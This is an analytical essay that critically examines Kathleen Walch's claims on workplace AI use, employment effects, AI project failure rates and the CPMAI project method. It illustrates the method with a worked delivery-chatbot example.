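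Hiding AI use seems to be common. *Why your employees are lying about using AI* (Redelinghuys, 2026) cited KPMG research in which 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own. Some hide it because their employer forbids it, a reason Walch didn't mention. Udinmwen reported that two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned tools. *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you* (Cawley, 2026) described others who keep their prompting methods private to stay ahead of their colleagues.

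Walch says prompts "should not be proprietary" and wants every organisation to keep a library of them. But if entries in the shared log include the author's name and the time saved, a manager can see who has spare time, so people may be reluctant to report honestly. A team could agree beforehand to let people keep some of the time they save and to count contributions to the log in their favour in performance reviews.

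Asking staff how much they use AI is unreliable, because some exaggerate. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reported that some overstate their AI skills for fear of losing their jobs. A manager learns more by comparing how long a task takes, and how many mistakes staff make, before and after they start using AI.

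### Jobs in general

Walch responds to the fear of job loss by describing AI as augmented intelligence, which takes over repetitive, dangerous or data-heavy tasks and frees staff for creative and strategic work. She told project managers in July 2025 that leaders should present AI this way, in *What questions do you have for expert Kathleen Walch*, a written question session that Laura Schofield ran for PMI. This is a fair description of what a company might aim for, but it is an honest message to staff only if the company has no plans to cut jobs.

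She was less absolute in a February 2025 interview. She repeated the saying that AI won't replace your job, but someone who knows AI will, and said that AI could replace "a task or a, certain role, but not replace me as the human". That distinction may not reassure someone whose role disappears. The saying also combines a claim about the number of jobs with a claim about who gets them, and the evidence on each is different.

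The most worrying findings on the number of jobs concern young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, with no similar decline where they mostly use it to assist their own work. So augmentation does seem to protect jobs, but people use AI mainly in this way in only some occupations.

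In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found a similar pattern in data on about 285,000 US firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that didn't, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. This can happen without layoffs, which may be why it is easy to miss from inside a company.

Other economists see little effect. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, compared shifts in the US mix of occupations with those that followed computers and the internet, and found no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their measure covers the whole workforce, so it could easily miss a fall among people in their early twenties in a few occupations. Economists also disagree about what caused the decline among young workers. Interest rates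 rose in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, and both changes hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline when they compared workers within the same firm and when they excluded technology firms. These results make the other explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at the AI company Anthropic, reached a conclusion between those of the two camps. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but tentative signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people. None of these studies covers the much stronger agents of late 2026. "AI won't replace your job" looks roughly right for experienced workers up to early 2026, but doubtful for people looking for their first job.

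The claim that people who understand AI gain an advantage has weaker support than its popularity suggests. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but by the end of 2024 their earnings and hours had not changed measurably compared with those of non-users, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%. An advantage may take longer to appear, or may affect who gets hired. But the people who seem to be losing out are in their early twenties, and they are hardly the group least familiar with chatbots.

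### Project managers

Project managers are Walch's own audience, and she wrote in July 2025 that "AI is not going to replace the Project Manager." She argued in the February interview that more and more projects will be AI projects, and somebody has to run them. In February 2026 she told QRP International that AI would handle routine work such as status updates, scheduling and risk calculations, and that the project manager would move from "task coordinator to strategic leader".

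None of the employment studies above looks at project managers separately, so Walch's argument has to be judged on its reasoning, which leaves out productivity. If AI lets someone who used to run four projects run five, the number of projects has to grow by 25% to keep the same number of project managers employed. That could happen, since cheaper projects may lead companies to start more of them. But Walch gives no figures for the productivity gain or the growth in projects, and her employer, PMI, has an obvious interest in the optimistic answer. PMI's generative AI report describes professionals who use AI in more than half of their projects as "leading the charge", but this doesn't show that AI put them ahead, since ambitious people may try new tools sooner.

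Her description of the future role also suggests that junior project coordinators are most at risk. Much of their work is status updates and scheduling, which is how many people learn to run a project. If AI takes over that work, an experienced manager may well become more strategic, while the company stops hiring the coordinator. This would match the pattern in the payroll data. Walch advises newcomers to learn about AI and earn her employer's certificate, which has no prerequisites. That could help one applicant beat another, but it doesn't replace the junior job where project managers used to get their experience.

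## Running an LLM project with CPMAI

Walch recommends that newcomers get a certificate in CPMAI, a six-phase method for AI projects. In her view, most failures come from how people run the project. They treat it like ordinary software development, start without a real business problem, use poor data or promise too much.

### Why projects fail

Schmelzer and Walch (2024), in *Why Most AI Projects Fail*, listed ten mistakes, and Walch cut the list to seven in her November 2025 Fortune article. Several involve data that is too scarce, full of errors, or different from the data the system will process in use. Others concern money, such as never defining the expected return or not budgeting for data preparation. Teams also expect too much of the technology, test it only in a lab, or leave it unattended once it is running. In 2025 Walch dropped falling for vendors' hype as a separate mistake and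 added poor project management. Her remedy is to find skilled project managers, whom her employer trains.

The main argument for giving AI projects their own method is that they are data projects. Schmelzer explained to The Digital Project Manager in October 2022 that two teams could build the same chatbot with the same technology, train it on different data and get completely different results.

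Walch told What's the BUZZ? in June 2025 that overpromising is the most common cause of failure. She also blames it for two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell because the technology had not done what was promised. In the October 2022 interview, she worried that it could cause a third. ChatGPT came out about a month later, and investment surged. Even without a winter, overpromising can make a single project fail, because it raises the standard for success. A chatbot that handles a third of all calls would be a failure if its sponsor had promised 90%, even though it would have beaten a promise of a quarter.

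Independent interviews support much of this diagnosis. RAND, a US think tank, interviewed data scientists and engineers for *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024). According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, the 65 interviewees named five main causes: misunderstandings about the problem, inadequate data, a preference for the newest technology, weak infrastructure, and problems too hard for AI. Walch's lists barely mention infrastructure but otherwise largely overlap with these causes.

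The interviewees build models for a living, so it isn't surprising that many of them blamed their leaders. Studying only failures also can't show that poor data causes them. That would require counting how many successful projects had poor data too, and neither RAND's interviews nor Walch's lists include that count.

Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes a field study in which Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues observed AI developers inside a multinational fashion company between October 2019 and December 2023. Karunakaran traced disappointing results to very early dealings between developers and other employees. This supports Walch's emphasis on agreeing on the problem first, although the evidence comes from one company and mostly from before ChatGPT.

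### How many projects fail?

The failure rates that Walch and Schmelzer cite for AI projects have risen. In October 2022 Schmelzer put the rate at 70% to 80%, a range he said people could find online, and the two repeated it in December 2024 without a source. In 2025 Walch wrote in *A practical guide to setting up successful AI projects*, published in Gulf Business, that over 80% fail, twice the rate of conventional IT projects, and by November she was citing 95%.

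The 80% figure matches RAND's wording, but RAND didn't measure it. *AI Apocalypse*, a blog article that quotes the RAND report at length, shows that the researchers introduced the figure with "by some estimates". Their 65 interviews could suggest reasons for failure but not a failure rate.

The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The report draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. Of the organisations, 60% had investigated generative AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into use. A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit.

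So the 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Wiblin (2026) pointed out that a quarter of those that did run one succeeded. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT did much better. Half of the organisations had piloted one, and 40% had successfully put one into use.

Walch wrote in Fortune that "only 5% of pilots" reach production with real value. The same mistake appears in the MIT report's summary, so she probably took it from there. She also wrote that fewer than 20% of enterprise systems got beyond the pilot stage, but 20% is the share of organisations that reached the pilot stage.

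Critics found other problems. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich (2025) quoted Wharton professor Kevin Werbach, who could not work out where the 95% came from and noted that an "unsuccessful" project might still have earned something. Challapally and colleagues measured returns six months after the pilot, yet reported that large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full use. In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025) observed that NANDA develops technology for AI agents and might gain from suggesting that current methods don't work, though he saw no sign that it had skewed the results.

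The sample is also very small. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's figure of a quarter is no more reliable, since it would be based on only about ten organisations that ran pilots. The tools also ran on models far weaker than those of late 2026.

The MIT interviews add a cause that is on neither of Walch's lists. Interviewees rated unwillingness to adopt new tools highest among the barriers to expanding pilots. Walch had recognised this problem in 2024, when she told TechTarget that a tool can fail because workers don't trust it or don't know how to use it.

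Newer figures, including those MyBusinessFuture reported in 2026, still vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The table also uses a survey that the computer maker Lenovo commissioned and IntuitionLabs cited.

| Share failing | Where the figure comes from | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | MyBusinessFuture, 2026 | The AI project fails outright |
| 42% | S&P Global, 2025, cited by Kahn | The company abandons a generative AI pilot |
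| Over 50% | Gartner, to the end of 2025, cited by MyBusinessFuture | The company shelves a generative AI project after the proof of concept |
| 75% | Challapally and colleagues, 2025 | An organisation pilots a task-specific tool without a marked, sustained effect |
| 88% | Capgemini, 2023, cited by Kahn | An AI pilot never reaches production |
| Over 90% | IDC, 900 Asia-Pacific organisations, cited by IntuitionLabs | A proof of concept misses its business goals |

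A manager can't use any of these figures as the odds for a new project. A chatbot that runs for years and saves nothing would pass the first test but fail the last. Large returns do seem uncommon. Stackpole reported in *What leaders still get wrong about AI* that few organisations had turned their experiments into big improvements in revenue or productivity. But Walch's advice to define success before starting doesn't depend on any of these percentages, so she could leave them out with little loss.

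### A parcel chatbot in six phases

Walch often illustrates CPMAI with the US Postal Service's package-tracking chatbot. She said in June 2025 that the service couldn't simply hire enough people for the holiday rush. The service started with only the package-tracking question, measured whether calls fell, and could then add the next most common questions.

In this example, a delivery company wants the same thing and rents an LLM from a provider. The tasks in each phase below come from *PMI-CPMAI™* (Walch and Schmelzer, 2025), which mostly describes training a model. The changes for a rented model are inferences, except where Walch or Schmelzer is named. Schmelzer did say on Projectified in early 2025 that the method should stay stable while the technology changes.

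In the **business understanding** phase, the company defines its problem and decides whether AI is worth using. Walch's go/no-go questions in Gulf Business include whether automation or ordinary programming could solve the problem, what return the company wants, and whether it has the data. Schmelzer has described the full test as nine traffic lights. The test should stop projects like those a RAND interviewee described, in which managers told teams to use AI on data that a few if-then rules could have handled.

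Renting a model is cheap at first, so this test is easy to skip, but the total charge grows with every conversation. The company also needs a better measure than total calls, which also fall when the holidays end or customers give up. It could count how many people phone within a day of using the chatbot.

**Data understanding.** The company finds out what data it needs, whether the data exists and who controls it. Walch warns that another department may hold up access for months, so she advises starting with the smallest usable set. A rented LLM already handles language, so the company doesn't need thousands of conversations to train it, but it does need live access to the tracking database and a few hundred real questions for testing. Existing records may not contain those questions, because a call centre may record how long each call lasted but not what the caller asked. RAND's researchers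 described a similar gap at a shopping site, which logged which links people clicked but not which products they had seen.

**Data preparation.** Teams usually remove errors and duplicates, combine sources and label examples for a model to learn from. Here, most of the work is making the company's own information usable. Somebody has to put tracking codes into plain language, write the correct answer to each test question and delete last year's delivery policy, which the LLM might otherwise quote instead of the new one.

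**Model development.** The company chooses a provider, writes the instructions, connects the model to the tracking database and decides when the chatbot should hand over to a person. These tasks replace choosing and training an algorithm. They are largely software work, so Walch's warning against running AI projects like software development applies less here than to a model trained from scratch. Schmelzer's 2022 advice still helps. He suggested starting with a chatbot that gives the same reply every time, so that colleagues can build the rest of the system while the AI team improves the chatbot.

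Some evidence favours buying. Challapally and colleagues found that customised tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools built internally. They warned that companies that buy may differ in other ways from those that build. Renting a model and building your own chatbot around it combines the two approaches, and they had too little data on hybrid projects to give a rate.

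**Model evaluation.** Walch said in June 2025 that companies need to check that AI tools perform as expected even when they didn't build them. Checking matters more with a rented model, because the company can't see exactly how the provider trained and tested it. The team can run the test questions it prepared earlier and compare the error rate with the threshold it set.

A purchased tool also has to beat cheaper alternatives. A lawyer told Challapally and colleagues that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but that she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she could guide it until she got what she needed.

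**Model operationalisation.** The company puts the chatbot on its website and makes someone responsible for it. Some of RAND's interviewees had seen models that worked in testing but were incompatible with a company's live systems. Renting a model avoids part of this problem because the provider runs it, but the company then depends on the provider's prices, updates and uptime. The company should keep the ordinary tracking page as a fallback.

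Walch and Schmelzer (2025) emphasise in *6 Phases to Run a Successful AI Project* that the team can return to an earlier phase at any point. The team can also repeat the whole cycle for the next question. Walch suggests that later rounds could add ten questions at a time, but that makes sense only when the questions carry similar risks. A question such as "Can you change my delivery address?" needs its own go/no-go decision, because a chatbot that changes an address can send a parcel to a thief.

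Walch recommends short sprints, the fixed work periods of agile software development, while RAND recommends committing a team to one problem for at least a year. A company can do both by keeping the same problem and releasing small improvements. The stronger objection to sprints comes from RAND's interviewees, many of whom said that agile development can suit AI badly because nobody can predict how long it will take to explore the data. Two-week sprints also wouldn't shorten a three-month wait for database access.

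### Pilots and proofs of concept

Walch says a proof of concept is "really proving nothing", because the people who built the system usually test it themselves, in controlled conditions with their best data. In a pilot, real customers mistype tracking numbers, ask two questions at once and get angry. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* also advises companies to test with actual users.

She goes a little too far, since a proof of concept can show that an idea doesn't work. If the chatbot gets easy questions wrong with clean data, the company can stop before any customer sees it. A good result means much less, especially with an LLM, because a team can build an impressive demonstration in a few days.

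A pilot can also show whether the chatbot reduces calls. Suppose the company offers it to 2,000 randomly chosen website visitors and shows another 2,000 the usual page. In the chatbot group, 240 people phone the call centre, compared with 300 in the other. Both groups visit during the same weeks, so the holiday rush can't explain the difference. At $6 a call, the company saves $360, and the chatbot costs $200 to run. But with groups this small, the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from about $110 to $610, so the company should run the pilot for longer before deciding.

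### Why monitoring continues

"There's no such thing as set it and forget it with AI," Walch told TechTarget in October 2024. Her reason is that the data a system receives changes over time (drift), so a model trained on older data performs worse. She recommends retraining it.

A rented LLM changes only when the provider changes it, so its answers can become outdated as the business changes. If the delivery company opens pickup lockers, the chatbot may keep telling customers to wait at home. The company can usually fix this by updating the chatbot's documents or instructions, without retraining the model. Prompts can also stop working after a model upgrade, so the company should repeat its test questions after every upgrade and every update to the documents or instructions. It should also read a sample of real conversations each week.

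Schmelzer says a team can declare a website done but not an AI system, though people who maintain websites might disagree. A more important difference is that a broken web page often shows an error message, while a chatbot can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Someone has to look for these mistakes, and the original budget should include that person's time. If running and checking the chatbot costs more than handling the calls it prevents, the company should switch it off.

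### CPMAI and CRISP-DM

CPMAI closely resembles the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), which a group of companies developed in the late 1990s for finding useful patterns in data. CRISP-DM's phases are business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. CPMAI keeps the first three names and slightly changes the others. Teams can go back to earlier phases in both methods.

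Walch's recollection that no formal method existed for AI projects needs qualification. She and Schmelzer acknowledged in a September 2025 article that CPMAI builds on CRISP-DM and Agile. They say it goes further by including governance, ethical oversight and business alignment in every phase.

CPMAI's business alignment adds little, since CRISP-DM already starts with business objectives. CRISP-DM also includes a plan for monitoring and maintenance. The ethical checks and the explicit decision about whether to use AI at all are more substantial changes. A team that already uses CRISP-DM could add both without adopting a new method, while a manager who knows neither method may find it convenient to learn everything together.

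Walch and Schmelzer call CPMAI "proven", but they don't compare projects that used it with projects that didn't. Walch says they have trained thousands of people, which shows demand for the course but not whether it works. Even a high success rate among certified managers would be weak evidence, because companies that pay for training may already run projects more carefully. With so many people taking the course, PMI could run a fairer test itself by training randomly chosen project teams and comparing their results with those of the other teams, using a definition of success agreed beforehand.
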